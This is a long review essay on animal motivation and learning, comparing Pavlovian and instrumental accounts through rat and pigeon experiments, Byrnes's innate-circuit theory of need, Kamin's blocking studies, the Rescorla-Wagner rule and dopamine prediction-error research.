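The constant *b* is a general preference for pressing, and π is the weight of the Pavlovian bias. A picture that predicts wins has a positive state value, which encourages pressing, while one that predicts losses has a negative value, which discourages it.

Suppose a player should do nothing to win. Pressing (go) has an action value of 0.1 and doing nothing (no-go) has an action value of 0.5. The state value is 0.5, *b* is 0 and π is 1. Go then scores 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 and no-go scores 0.5, although pressing wins less money. The player has learned the action values correctly but still favours the wrong response. With these values, go scores higher whenever π is greater than 0.8. The model turns scores into probabilities, so the player would press slightly more often than not.

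As the player gets better at holding back, the picture predicts more money, which creates a stronger urge to press. Some people never fully overcame this bias. Of the 30 who did the task in a brain scanner, 11 failed to reach the experimenters' standard for learning all four pictures. The experiment shows that predicted reward can bias action, but not that hunger or thirst changes the bias, because neither changed during the experiment.

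The bias also depends on what the action is, which a simple link between reward and movement would not explain. Huys, Cools and colleagues (2011), in *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence*, had 46 people sort mushrooms on a screen. In one block, "go" meant moving the cursor onto a mushroom to collect it, and in the other it meant moving the cursor away or releasing a button to reject it. Background pictures that had predicted gains made people more likely to collect a mushroom and less likely to act to reject one. Pictures that had predicted losses had the opposite effects.

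Recent experiments have again found the bias, but its source is less certain. In *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* (2026), people in the session without active stimulation pressed more for cues that offered wins than for cues that threatened losses. Swart and others argued in 2017 that such a bias arises partly during instrumental learning, because people learn more readily from rewarded presses and less readily from punished inaction. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* (2026) found that a Pavlovian bias explained its results better than this learning bias did. But it acknowledges that most experiments supporting a learning bias used separate cues for left and right presses, a design better suited to telling the two explanations apart.

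A 2026 experiment on obsessive-compulsive disorder, *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior*, suggests that acting can also affect how people value a cue. After learning, participants chose which of two cues was more likely to bring reward, and they tended to favour cues that had required a press. Differences in past outcomes did not explain this preference. A model that adds the state value to the score for go does not explain it either, because it includes the influence of value on action but not the reverse.

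### What sets the strength of the bias

*The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) models how the strength of a Pavlovian bias affects pigeons that peck a lit key even though pecking cancels their grain. The model gives the Pavlovian pull towards pecking a weight of ω, between 0 and 1, and the instrumental advantages a weight of 1 − ω. Holding back earned a reward of 1 and pecking earned nothing. The simulated bird learned to hold back on nearly every trial when ω was 0.2, but held back on only about 40% of trials when ω was 0.8.

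The two influences balance when ω is two-thirds. If the bird holds back half the time, the lit key has a value of one half, so the pull towards pecking is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The instrumental preference for holding back is also 1/3 (1/3 × 1).

Dayan and colleagues also simulated an animal finding its way around a fence to food. When another part of the maze contained a light that had predicted food, an animal with a large ω went to the light from almost any starting point. They suggest that people who abandon a diet for a cream bun may be responding to a nearby reward in a similar way, rather than caring too little about the future.

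In the pigeon simulation, the key's value is a running average of past rewards. A bird that had just eaten its fill would therefore be as strongly attracted to the key as a hungry bird. For hunger to change the attraction immediately, the model would need something like the computed Pavlovian value that Dayan and Berridge later proposed.

Dayan and colleagues set ω by hand for each simulation. Dorfman and Gershman (2019), in *Controllability governs the balance between Pavlovian and instrumental action selection*, propose that the brain adjusts this weight according to which system predicts reward better. The Pavlovian system predicts reward from the cue alone, while the instrumental system uses both the cue and the action. The instrumental system can learn more, but it has more to estimate from the same experience, so chance events can distort its predictions more easily. If actions make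 little difference to reward, the Pavlovian system's simpler prediction is often better.

Suppose the Pavlovian system gives a reward a probability of 0.6, and the instrumental system gives it 0.9. If the reward arrives, the odds favouring the Pavlovian system fall by a third, because 0.6/0.9 is two-thirds. If it does not arrive, those odds quadruple, because the Pavlovian system gave that outcome a probability of 0.4 and the instrumental system gave it 0.1.

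Dorfman and Gershman tested the idea in two online experiments. Pressing the space bar earned a reward on 75% of trials for one coloured square, and not pressing did so equally often for another. For a third square, pressing earned a reward on 50% of trials in the low-control condition and on 80% in the high-control condition. They measured the bias as how much more accurate people were at pressing for a reward than at holding back for one.

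The bias was larger under low control, both when different people did each condition and when the same people did both. A general tendency to repeat rewarded presses would have produced the opposite result, since pressing was rewarded more often under high control. But the differences were small, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations, and the analysis left out about 30% of the people recruited because they were too inaccurate. The experiments also offered only rewards, so they did not test whether low control strengthens the tendency to freeze when people face a possible loss.

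*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025) instead bases the Pavlovian weight on how uncertain outcomes have been. It criticises Dorfman and Gershman's weight for fluctuating even when a person's control stays the same. However, its own measure cannot distinguish uncontrollable outcomes from unpredictable ones, so the paper does not settle which of the two matters.

### Why an action should need re-tasting

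After they became full, Balleine's rats kept pressing for pellets at their old rate until they had eaten the pellets in that state. Reinforcement learning does not predict this without a further assumption. A rat that computes the value of pressing knows that pressing yields pellets, and its brain receives signals that it is full, so it should not have to taste the pellets again to work out the new value. If a salt-depleted rat can work out the new value of a cue without tasting salt, a full rat should be able to do the same for pressing.

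Dickinson and Balleine assume that the rat learns the value of pellets by eating them, and this assumption explains the delay in pressing. But the values used in Pavlovian evaluation must then come from another source, because the rats that approached the salt lever had no pleasant memory of the salt solution.

Daw, Niv and Dayan suggested that the rat may know the new value but be uncertain about it, because its motivational state has changed. A cached value reflects neither the change nor the added uncertainty. If the more certain system controls behaviour, the rat will press out of habit until tasting the pellets makes the new value more certain. Dayan and Berridge add that Pavlovian predictions may be less uncertain, because they do not require estimating whether an action produces the outcome. The same knowledge could then change a response to a cue immediately and an action only later.

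This explanation does not easily account for Balleine and Dickinson's 1991 experiment, in which rats pressed for sucrose in only one session before becoming ill. According to the uncertainty theory, model-based control should usually dominate early in training, because the animal has too little experience to have learned reliable cached values. The theory could explain why those rats had to taste sucrose again only if a habit that was still weak controlled their pressing. That could happen if the rats were extremely uncertain about the new value of sucrose, but the experiment did not measure their uncertainty.

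Drugs that block dopamine receptors reduce how strongly cues motivate animals, but they do not stop animals from learning an outcome's new value by tasting it. Dayan and Berridge take this as some reason to think that Pavlovian and instrumental evaluation use different mechanisms, though they consider the question open. They suggest disrupting the signals from the prefrontal cortex to dopamine neurons and testing whether a cue's value still changes as soon as the animal's need does.

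## The view that innate circuits read learned predictions

Dayan and Berridge left open how a rat short of sodium for the first time could work out what salt is now worth. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, proposes that an innate circuit makes the prospect of salt attractive when the body lacks sodium, so the rat has to learn only that salt is coming.

This proposal is Byrnes's own, and he admits that he has no conclusive evidence for it. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience*, whose writer had suggested in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, calls it a remarkable synthesis. Byrnes studies motivation to learn how people might control the motives of a future AI that learns as a brain does. When he wrote about the salt lever in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, he did not know about the experiments on incentive learning. He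 has since marked that post as out of date, and his later version tries to explain both sets of results.

### Innate rules and learned forecasts

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* presents Byrnes's theory, which combines large-scale learning with specific evolved reflexes. In the chapter *Two subsystems*, he estimates that more than 90% of the brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and amygdala, produces useless output at first and improves through learning. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, follows rules set by the genome. When an animal is undernourished, for example, these circuits produce a feeling of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, and reduce fertility.

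An innate rule cannot refer directly to something the animal has learned. Byrnes illustrates this with the mouse's innate tendency to run from a dark shape expanding overhead, which may be a bird. The mouse's visual cortex might learn to recognise such shapes, but the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will recognise them, so it cannot connect those neurons to the escape response. The mouse therefore needs a separate, innate detector. A rat has no innate detector for a metal lever that comes before salt.

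Byrnes thinks learned predictors solve this problem. The genome fixes what each predictor forecasts, such as the taste of salt, nausea or goosebumps, and the animal learns what to base the forecast on. When a rat tastes salt, an innate taste circuit sends a signal to the salt predictor, which adjusts its connections so that the cortical activity from just beforehand will produce the forecast next time. That activity can represent a sight, a plan or something the rat is only imagining.

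He believes there are hundreds of these bodily forecasts. A much larger predictor forecasts how well things are going in general. Innate circuits combine all the forecasts with information about the body and produce a signal that Byrnes calls valence. If valence is positive, the animal goes ahead with what it is thinking of doing, and if it is negative, the animal drops the idea and thinks of something else. In simplified form:

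valence = innate response, if the senses or bodily forecasts trigger one; otherwise the forecast of worth

Valence also trains the forecast of worth. Byrnes gives the example of feeling cold and going upstairs for a sweater. Nothing warms him during the thirty seconds this takes, so valence equals the forecast, which is high enough to keep him walking. Once he has the sweater on, its warmth triggers an innate response, which trains the forecast. Because he has kept the same idea in mind throughout, the warmth can train the forecast for that idea in a single step.

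This resembles temporal-difference learning, but a standard learner adds up future rewards, whereas Byrnes's predictor forecasts only the next innate response. If two pleasures worth 1 each lie ahead, a standard learner that does not discount later rewards learns to predict 2, and his learns to predict 1. He thinks the brain is closer to his version, partly because a stubbed toe that hurt for forty seconds does not later seem twice as bad as one that hurt for twenty. But he doubts the choice matters much to the overall theory.

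### Two ways for a need to change behaviour

A change of bodily state can alter valence by a learned route or an innate one. One can write the two as functions:

forecast of worth = learned function (current thought, how the body feels)

innate response = fixed function (bodily forecasts, state of the body)

On the learned route, the predicted value of an outcome changes. The feeling of thirst is one of the inputs to this prediction, so a rat that has enjoyed sugar water when thirsty can learn that sugar water is valuable in that state. On the innate route, a prediction about the body stays the same but the innate response to it changes, so the animal does not need to have experienced the outcome in its new state.

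Byrnes thinks the rats' behavior toward the salt lever depended on an innate response to a learned prediction. The lever makes a normal rat predict both that salt is about to arrive and that things are about to go badly. The salt prediction triggers no positive innate response, so the negative prediction prevails and the rat backs away. When the rat lacks sodium, the same salt prediction triggers a strongly positive innate response that overrides the negative prediction, and the rat acts on its idea of approaching the lever.

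Byrnes gives two reasons why Dickinson and Dawson's rats did not favour the sugar-water lever when thirsty. They had drunk sugar water only when hungry, so their forecast of its worth could not take thirst into account. The idea of pressing the lever also did not produce a bodily forecast of drinking strong enough to trigger an innate response. On this account, the rats had learned that pressing led to sugar water, and their innate circuits responded to drinking according to thirst, but nothing connected the two.

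Rats that had already drunk sugar water when thirsty could use the learned route. When they thought of pressing the lever for sugar water while thirsty, they forecast that it would be worth a lot. Byrnes regards this part of his theory as basically the same as Dickinson and Balleine's, with pleasure providing the signal that trains the forecast.

He is less certain about the salt lever. The rats may sometimes have been slightly short of salt and eaten mildly salty food, and the learned route could then have generalised to the lever. He thinks this is less likely, but the possibility makes his theory harder to refute, because he can explain an immediate change in behaviour by either route.

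### How far ahead the forecasts reach

Byrnes therefore has to explain why the salt lever produced a bodily forecast and the idea of pressing for sugar water did not. His main suggestion is that bodily forecasts fade quickly when delays, distractions or intermediate steps come before an outcome, while the forecast of worth extends much further ahead. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as it withdrew. A rat working for sugar water had to press, walk to the magazine, open the flap and drink.

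This would explain why hunger immediately affected how often Balleine's rats pushed the flap but not how often they pressed the lever. The flap might also have smelled of food, but the 1995 experiment with two actions in sequence also found that need affected the action nearer to the food more directly. Byrnes adds that a gap of a few seconds between a cue and a shock makes it much harder to learn that the cue predicts the shock. People who train pets with a clicker have to time the click to within a fraction of a second.

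Byrnes also gives the example of someone whose crush is about to come in and ask them out. They may blush and feel their heart race. If the crush first wants them to find a job, they may still be motivated two months later to check the spelling in an application, but checking it will not make their heart race. Byrnes thinks the brain gives the forecast of worth more processing power, which fits the longer period it covers. He estimates that in rodents it occupies about a fifth of the extended striatum, a group of regions that includes the nucleus accumbens and part of the amygdala, while each bodily forecast occupies a tiny fraction of one per cent.

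Timing alone does not quite explain the difference. Byrnes treats the eight seconds before the salt as no delay, because a rat's thoughts are much the same when the sound starts as when the sound is about to end. But a rat might also think about sugar water all the way from the lever to the magazine, just as Byrnes thinks about his sweater all the way upstairs. If a constant idea lets the forecast of worth work across a delay, he needs another reason why it does not do the same for a bodily forecast. Perhaps the small predictors cannot recognise complicated plans, or need more training to do so.

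In January 2026, Byrnes corrected his use of Dickinson's watermelon as an example of a nausea forecast that worked only at close range. He had chosen it because Dickinson set off for the market without feeling sick. But after Dickinson had tasted the fruit again, even the distant idea of eating watermelon would probably have made him feel sick. Byrnes still thinks the forecast of worth generally reaches further than bodily forecasts, but he now accepts that some bodily forecasts, at least in people, reach further than he had suggested.

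He offers two explanations. The brain may have several nausea predictors, some in the amygdala and some in the insula (a part of the cortex), and the more sensitive ones may train the others when a person tastes the food again. Or the predictors may at first link sickness only to signals that require the real food, such as its smell, and later to signals that imagining the food can also produce. Either explanation weakens the simple contrast, because re-tasting would change bodily forecasts as well as the forecast of worth.

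The rats that pressed for salt as soon as they lacked it might seem to contradict Byrnes, since they too had to walk from the lever to the drink. Byrnes replies that the chamber itself had become a signal for salt, with no delay. Being in the chamber produced a weak prediction of salt, which made valence positive for whatever the rat thought of doing, and pressing the lever was an obvious option. This explains why free salt worked as well as earned salt, and it closely resembles the two-process explanation.

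### Two complaints about the usual terms

Byrnes believes that the distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental learning matters more to the experimenter than to the rat. The experimenter decides whether an outcome depends on the rat's behaviour, but the rat's predictors respond to its thoughts, which can include a sound, a plan or both. In his theory, Pavlovian experiments mostly involve bodily forecasts and instrumental experiments mostly involve the forecast of worth, with some exceptions. For example, a rat that has never mated might think of mating, and the resulting bodily forecasts could be enough to make it mate.

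Byrnes objects to how Nicholas Mackintosh, in a 1983 book, interpreted rats running down an alley to food. In a 1960 experiment, rats walked to an empty box at the end of an alley. The experimenters later put them directly into the box with food in it, and the next time the rats were in the alley, they ran fast. Mackintosh took this as evidence of Pavlovian control, because running had never earned them food. Byrnes thinks the rats expected food in the box and went to get it, which he considers a clear case of instrumental behaviour.

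Mackintosh also cited an experiment by Logan in which rats got food only if they took long enough to reach it, yet they ran too fast on about half or more of the trials. Byrnes gives the same explanation, but it is less convincing here, because a rat that understood what its running led to should have slowed down.

His other complaint is that "model-based" covers two very different things. One is a learned model of the world, from which a person can predict that jumping into a lake will ruin their phone. The other is an innate rule that makes expected salt attractive when sodium is low, but does not predict anything. Rats without a neocortex can still revalue what they learned about salt. This supports him, because it suggests that such revaluation does not need the kind of model he attributes to the cortex.

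This disagreement is partly about words. Dayan and Berridge call a value model-based if the brain computes it from a predicted outcome and the present need, which includes a value computed by applying an innate rule to a prediction of salt. Byrnes also dislikes calling habits model-free, because he thinks the cortex represents habitual actions in its model of the world too. In his view, with enough repetition, the thought of walking to the shelf where the sweets are becomes attractive even when the person is not thinking of sweets.

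### What the older theories can answer

Most of Williams and Williams's pigeons kept pecking the lit key on an omission schedule, in which pecking cancelled the grain. If the distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental learning mattered only to the experimenter, the schedule should eventually have stopped the pecking. Byrnes could say that the light produces a prediction of grain, which triggers pecking as an innate response. He already separates voluntary actions, which depend on valence, from involuntary ones such as crying, which need not. But a peck that depends on what the light predicts, and persists even though it prevents the grain, is what the older theories mean by a Pavlovian response.

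Byrnes's theory also has to explain general and specific transfer separately, because Corbit and Balleine found, by damaging the brain, that the two depend on different parts of the amygdala. Byrnes places some of the bodily predictors in the central part, which general transfer needs, so he could attribute general transfer to them. Specific transfer requires something more, perhaps the backward link from food to action that Pavlov proposed. He would also have to explain why making the rat full does not always weaken specific transfer, although it should make the food less attractive.

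These results show that Byrnes's theory needs some version of the distinction he criticises, even if that distinction is between processes in the brain and does not match the experimenter's procedures. They do not refute the theory, which has many predictors and two routes.

### Experiments that could decide

A good test would vary the delay between an action and its outcome without changing how reliably the action produces that outcome. For example, thirsty rats could push a single rod to the left for a sodium solution and to the right for a potassium solution. A tube would deliver the fluid into the mouth immediately for one group and after ten seconds for the other. The rod would withdraw after each push so that both groups earned the same amount. The experimenters would then deplete the rats of sodium and test them in extinction.

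Byrnes's theory predicts that the rats with no delay will favour pushing left, even though they have not tasted sodium while depleted. Dickinson and Balleine's theory predicts that neither group will have a preference until the rats have tasted sodium while depleted. The two-process view predicts that the rats will push the rod more in both directions, because the same rod has preceded both fluids.

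If only the group with no delay favoured the left, the delay might have kept the other rats from learning which direction produced sodium. To check this, the experimenters could let some of the delayed group taste sodium while depleted, away from the rod. If these rats then pushed left, they must have learned that pushing left produced sodium. Defenders of the older theory could still argue that the feel of pushing left had become a Pavlovian cue for sodium. The experimenters could test that by cancelling the sodium whenever a rat pushed left and seeing whether it kept pushing left anyway.

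Adding a delay between the salt lever and the salt would be less informative. Byrnes expects the delay to weaken the lever's sudden attraction, but the same result follows from Dayan's 2001 model, in which need has more effect on cues close to the outcome, and from Zhang and colleagues' equation, in which need adjusts only the immediate reward. Filling the delay with an unrelated task would better distinguish Byrnes's view from these models, because Byrnes expects distraction to weaken a bodily forecast even when the delay is no longer.

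Brain recordings could show where need first has its effect. Byrnes places many of the bodily predictors in the shell of the nucleus accumbens, and his theory implies that their prediction of salt should be about the same whether or not the rat lacks sodium. The change should appear first in the hypothalamus or brainstem. Robinson and Berridge found their largest increase in Fos in the accumbens shell of sodium-depleted rats that saw the salt lever, which fits his theory poorly. But Fos builds up too slowly to show which region responded first, and innate circuits also send signals back to the predictors, so the change in valence could have caused the activity in the shell.

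## Whether overshadowing and blocking separate the two kinds of learning

Byrnes thinks the distinction between Pavlovian and instrumental learning matters more to the experimenter than to the rat. Anyone who disagrees needs a way to tell the two apart by how they work. Some introductions offer one by listing overshadowing and blocking as features of Pavlovian learning and not mentioning them when describing instrumental learning.

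Overshadowing occurs when an experimenter presents two cues together before an outcome, and the animal learns less about each than it would have if that cue had appeared alone. Blocking occurs when the experimenter adds a new cue to one that already predicts the outcome well. The animal then learns little about the new cue, even though the outcome follows it every time.

### Kamin's experiments

Leon Kamin, in *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, a paper he wrote for a symposium in April 1967, described experiments on blocking with more than 1,000 rats. He first taught hungry rats to press a bar for food. While they were pressing, he turned on a noise, a light or both for three minutes and then gave them a half-second shock, whatever they were doing. Rats that expect a shock press less, so he measured what they had learned with a suppression ratio:

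suppression ratio = presses during the cue ÷ (presses during the cue + presses in the three minutes before it)

A ratio of .50 means the cue did not affect pressing, and a ratio of 0 means the rat stopped pressing. The contingency was Pavlovian, although Kamin measured its effect on an instrumental action.

In the basic experiment, one group had eight trials in which the noise and light came on together before the shock. Another group had the same eight trials after 16 trials in which the noise alone came before the shock. Kamin then tested both groups with the light alone. He later varied the number of trials and the strength of the shock.

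| Training with the noise alone | Training with noise and light together | Suppression ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 trials | .05 |
| 16 trials | 8 trials | .45 |
| 16 trials | 24 trials | .45 |
| 4 trials | 8 trials | .26 |
| 16 trials | 8 trials with a shock four times as strong | .14 |
| 8 trials with the stronger shock | 8 trials with the stronger shock | .36 |

Without earlier training, the light almost stopped the rats from pressing. After 16 trials with the noise alone, the light had almost no effect, and tripling the number of trials with both cues did not make it more effective. The extra shocks that the blocked rats received do not explain the result, because rats that had the same trials in the opposite order, with the noise alone last, suppressed more to the light. When Kamin swapped the two cues, the light also blocked learning about the noise.

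The rats noticed the light, although Kamin had expected the noise to hold their attention. In 153 rats trained with the noise, the median ratio was .02 on the last trial before he added the light and .15 on the next, before the shock could have produced any new learning. They also learned a little about the light on that trial. When he later paired the light alone with shock, rats that had received it once in the compound learned as fast as rats that had received it eight times, and both groups learned faster than rats new to it.

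He concluded that a shock causes learning only if it surprises the animal. The rats already expected a shock after the noise, so they learned little about the light. A much stronger shock surprised them, and they learned about the light too. Presenting the noise 12 times without shock before adding the light also removed the block, because the rats no longer expected a shock after the noise.

Kamin thought the same process could explain overshadowing. Rats readily learned about a faint noise when it was trained alone, but when he trained it together with the light from the start, they later showed almost no suppression to the noise. Rats learn about the light faster, so the light could have come to predict the shock before they had learned much about the noise, and then blocked further learning about the noise.

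### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the idea of surprise into an equation in 1972. For each cue present on a trial:

change in strength = learning rate × (maximum strength the outcome supports − summed strength of all the cues present)

The part in brackets is the prediction error. The rule adds up the predictions of all the cues before calculating the error, so learning about one cue depends on the others. Temporal-difference learning extends the same kind of error to successive moments within a trial.

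Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and the maximum is 100. After 20 trials alone, cue A has a strength of about 98.8, which leaves an error of 1.2. If the experimenter then adds cue B, B gains about 0.2 on the first trial and about 0.6 over ten trials.

If A and B appear together from the start, each gains 20 on the first trial. Their combined strength is then 40, so the next error is 60 and each gains 12. After ten trials, each has about 49.7. A cue trained alone would have reached about 89 by then, so the rule also produces overshadowing.

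| Training | Strength of B with a shared error | Strength of B with its own error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 trials of A, then 10 of A with B | 0.6 | 89 |
| 4 trials of A, then 10 of A with B | 20 | 89 |
| 10 trials of A with B from the start | 49.7 | 89 |

The last column assumes that the animal calculates a separate error for each cue. The cues would then not compete, and B would reach about 89 whatever had happened to A. With a shared error, the rule gives the same order as Kamin's ratios of .45, .26 and .05. The rule also fits the effect of the stronger shock. If that shock raised the maximum to 200 when B first appeared, B would gain about 50 over ten trials instead of 0.6.

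Some results do not fit this rule. It implies that adding a new cue with a strength of zero should leave the summed prediction unchanged, but adding the light made Kamin's rats less sure that a shock was coming. It also implies that two equally noticeable cues trained together will share the maximum strength however long training lasts, but Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) cite experiments in which overshadowing shrank with longer training, and others in which it shrank when the cues lasted longer or the trials came closer together.

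Another explanation is that animals learn about the weaker cue but do not show it. Blaisdell, Denniston and colleagues (2000) produced recovery from overshadowing by later pairing a cue with a different event, which they consider more compatible with a failure to express learning than with a failure to learn. Kamin had found no such recovery from blocking. His rats still showed no suppression to the light when he presented the noise 12 times without shock after the compound training instead of before it. However, 12 presentations may have been too few to rule out a failure of expression.

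### Competition when reward depends on an action

Kamin mentions that H. M. Jenkins found very similar results with pigeons that earned food in an operant discrimination. *Unblocking in a runway discrimination problem produced by a surprising reduction*, from the 1980s, lists further demonstrations of blocking in operant chambers and runways. These results count against the idea that blocking is unique to Pavlovian contingencies, because the animals had to respond to get the reward.

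But a stimulus that signals when a response will be rewarded also predicts the reward. Two such stimuli could therefore be competing for a Pavlovian association with food, while the animal learns about its action in some other way. Competition between a stimulus and an action would be better evidence that overshadowing and blocking also occur in instrumental learning.

Pearce and Hall (1978) and St Claire-Smith (1979) reported what looked like such a case. Their rats pressed a lever on a variable-interval schedule, in which a press earns food only after an unpredictable wait, so most presses earned nothing. For some rats, a brief signal came between each successful press and the food. These rats pressed much more slowly than rats that received the same signals at random times.

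The overshadowing explanation is that the signal competed with the press. Food followed every signal but only a few presses, so the signal was the better predictor and left the press only weakly linked to food. The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts the same result if the press is included as a cue in the summed prediction. The signal and the press share the prediction error on rewarded trials, but the press loses strength each time no food follows it.

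The signal might also have slowed pressing by attracting the rats away from the lever. Roberts, Tarpy and Cooney (1985), in *The effects of signaled reward on sign tracking and response rate*, tested this by filming rats whose signal was a half-second flash of light above the lever. In their second experiment, rats that saw the flash before each pellet spent more time with their noses close to the light than rats that saw it at random. They also pressed less, at 6.4 times a minute compared with 14.2. When the experimenters left out the time spent near the light, the rates were 6.6 and 15.0, so inspecting the light explained very little of the difference.

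Sounds can slow pressing too, although a rat can't approach a sound as easily as a light. In an experiment by Hall, pigeons could peck two keys, and a light accompanied the rewards from only one of them. Pecking slowed only on that key, which would be surprising if the light simply distracted the birds from both.

Roberts and Tarpy also doubted the overshadowing explanation. They proposed that a signal helps rats learn how the schedule works. On a variable-interval schedule, a rat can press less often without losing much food, so slower pressing might mean that it has learned the schedule better. *Effects of signaled reward in instrumental conditioning* (Tarpy and Roberts, 1985) tested this with two schedules that require different behaviour.

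On one schedule, rats had to wait ten seconds before pressing again. Rats with the signal pressed less often and made fewer presses for each pellet. On the other schedule, rats had to make three presses within a time limit that the experimenters gradually shortened to 0.6 seconds. Rats with the signal came to press faster, and again needed fewer presses for each pellet. If the signal had weakened the link between pressing and food, pressing should have slowed on both schedules.

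Reed (2003), in *The effect of signaled reinforcement on rats' fixed-interval responding*, similarly found that the effect of a signal depended on the schedule. A tone that accompanied food slowed pressing when the interval between available rewards varied, but sped it up when the interval was fixed. A light in one place slowed pressing even when the interval was fixed, so attraction to a light probably does matter in some experiments.

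Tarpy and Roberts also claimed that the signal made pressing more resistant to satiety, and took this as evidence that it strengthened the press. After five days of free food, rats from the experiment with the ten-second wait pressed at 81% of their earlier rate if they had received the signal before food, and at 61% if they had received it at random. But the two groups then pressed at similar rates, 4.7 and 4.3 presses a minute, and the percentages differed partly because the rats that received the signal before food had pressed more slowly to begin with.

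Persistence after satiety is also an ambiguous sign of learning, because a rat that presses out of habit may persist more than one that knows what pressing produces. Pressing still earned pellets in this test, so the test could not show what the rats remembered about the outcome.

The response rates that Pearce and Hall and Tarpy and Roberts measured are compatible with several kinds of learning, so a revaluation test in extinction would address the question more directly. If the signal had weakened the action-outcome link, an aversion to the food should reduce pressing less in rats trained with the signal than in rats trained without it. If the signal had helped the rats learn the contingency, the aversion should reduce their pressing at least as much as it does in rats trained without the signal.

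Reinforcement-learning theory gives another reason to expect competition in instrumental as well as Pavlovian learning. An actor-critic model uses the same prediction error to train values and actions, so a reward that cues already predict does little to strengthen a new cue or a new action.

### Fifteen failures to find blocking

If competition were a distinguishing feature of Pavlovian learning, it should also appear reliably when the contingency is Pavlovian. In *The elusive nature of the blocking effect*, Maes, Boddez and colleagues (2016) report 15 experiments with mice and rats, ten with shock as the outcome and five with food, in which it did not. They wanted a dependable blocking procedure for studying the brain and expected to find one easily, because some of them had obtained blocking before.

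Their control group differed from Kamin's main one. Both groups received the same number of outcomes in the first phase, but the outcome followed cue A for one group and a different cue, B, for the other. Both groups then received A together with a new cue, X. At the test, the group first trained with A should have responded less to X.

The final experiment was an exact replication of a published one, with 60 rats and a plan that the experimenters registered in advance. Each rat had 150 pairings of a sound with food, then 50 pairings of a sound and a light together with food. The experimenters counted how often the rats put their heads into the food magazine while the light was on. Neither group responded much to the light, and there was no sign of blocking.

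Four of the other experiments had only eight rats each, split between two groups. Maes and colleagues calculated that even these had a better than 70% chance of finding an effect as large as those in similar published work. But they suspect that journals mostly published the larger effects, in which case the true chance was lower. The collection still matters because it includes nearly all the animal blocking experiments that the senior researcher, Tom Beckers, had run or supervised since 2004. It leaves out two because important details were lost, and those had also failed to show blocking.

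Soto (2018), in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that newer theories could have predicted most of the results. In 10 of the 15 experiments, A and X were both sounds. According to these theories, an animal tends to treat similar cues presented together as a new whole, so less of what it has learned about A carries over to the combination. The outcome remains partly surprising, so the animal can learn about X. Kamin had combined a sound with a light, which should make blocking easier to find.

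In three of the remaining five experiments, the control group barely responded to X, which left no room for the blocked group to respond less. Maes and colleagues had acknowledged this problem. The other two experiments used mice, with a light as A and a tone as X. Soto suggests that the tone was more noticeable to the mice than the light. He also cites *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (Sanderson, Jones and Austen, 2016), which found that a visual cue blocked a sound in mice only if training with the visual cue continued well after responding had stopped increasing.

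The explanation is plausible, but Soto acknowledges that he knew of no direct test of whether cues of the same kind produce less blocking. Other researchers had obtained blocking with similar cues, and in six of the ten experiments with two sounds the difference was in the expected direction but was not statistically reliable. In their reply, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes and colleagues disputed that the results were unsurprising.

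Soto also points out that support for the Rescorla-Wagner rule never depended on blocking alone. The rule also predicted that cues can lose strength while the reward continues. If cues A and B have each reached a strength of 100 separately, together they predict 200. When the reward first follows both cues together, the error is −100, and with a learning rate of 0.2 each cue loses 20. Rescorla reported this effect, called overexpectation, in 1970.

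Blocking is a poor test of whether learning is Pavlovian, because an animal can learn a Pavlovian relation without showing blocking and can show blocking when reward depends on a response. The failures to find blocking do not show that cues never compete.

### Dopamine and the prediction error

Experiments on dopamine neurons support the idea that learning depends on an error that cues share. In 2001, Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz recorded from these neurons in monkeys, using a version of Kamin's design. The monkeys first saw one picture followed by a liquid reward and another without a reward. The experimenters then added a new picture to each and followed both pairs with the reward. When the new pictures appeared alone, the monkeys licked in anticipation mainly at the one they had seen with the unrewarded picture. The dopamine neurons also responded much more to that picture than to the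 other new picture, which was blocked.

Steinberg and colleagues tested in 2013 whether dopamine caused the learning, which the recordings alone could not show. They used rats whose dopamine neurons they could activate with light. They trained one cue with sucrose, then added a second cue and activated the neurons as the sucrose arrived. The sucrose was no longer surprising, but the activation imitated the burst that a surprising reward produces. These rats later responded more to the added cue than control rats did, including controls that had received the activation at other times, so an artificial error signal was enough to weaken blocking.

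Researchers disagree about what the animal learns from a prediction error. In 2017, Sharpe and colleagues used a blocking design in which cues predicted another cue instead of a reward. Activating dopamine neurons restored learning about the blocked relation, which suggests that dopamine can help animals link one stimulus to another and does more than attach a stored value to a cue.

More broadly, researchers dispute whether dopamine signals prediction error at all. Jeong, Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022 that it helps an animal look back from a reward to find what caused it. Qian, Uchida and colleagues defended prediction error in 2025 with an experiment that gave mice extra rewards between trials. Unsignalled extra rewards reduced both licking and the dopamine response to the original cue, while extra rewards with their own signal had less effect. Temporal-difference learning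 could explain these results if the mice treated the time between trials as a situation with its own value, but the looking-back model did not fit them.

That result makes prediction error more credible, but it comes from testing how dopamine responds when free rewards change a contingency. It does not settle whether animals fail to learn about blocked cues or fail to show what they have learned, which is still disputed. The dopamine experiments also do not separate Pavlovian from instrumental learning, because the same error could train both.

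### Which stimulus can bring a need to bear on action

Competition between stimuli may still matter for motivation, because it should influence which of them an animal links to an outcome. If hunger or a lack of salt later makes that outcome attractive, the stimulus with the strongest link should affect behaviour most. This is an inference, because the blocking experiments of Kamin and of Maes and colleagues did not change the animals' needs between training and test.

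The inference provides a test of the two-process explanation of why sodium-depleted rats press more in a chamber where they once drank salt solution. If the chamber excites them because it predicts salt, sounding a tone just before each salt delivery should weaken the chamber's influence, because the tone predicts the salt better. When these rats later lack sodium, the chamber without the tone should increase their pressing less than it does in rats that received salt with no tone. Their pressing should increase more when the tone plays.

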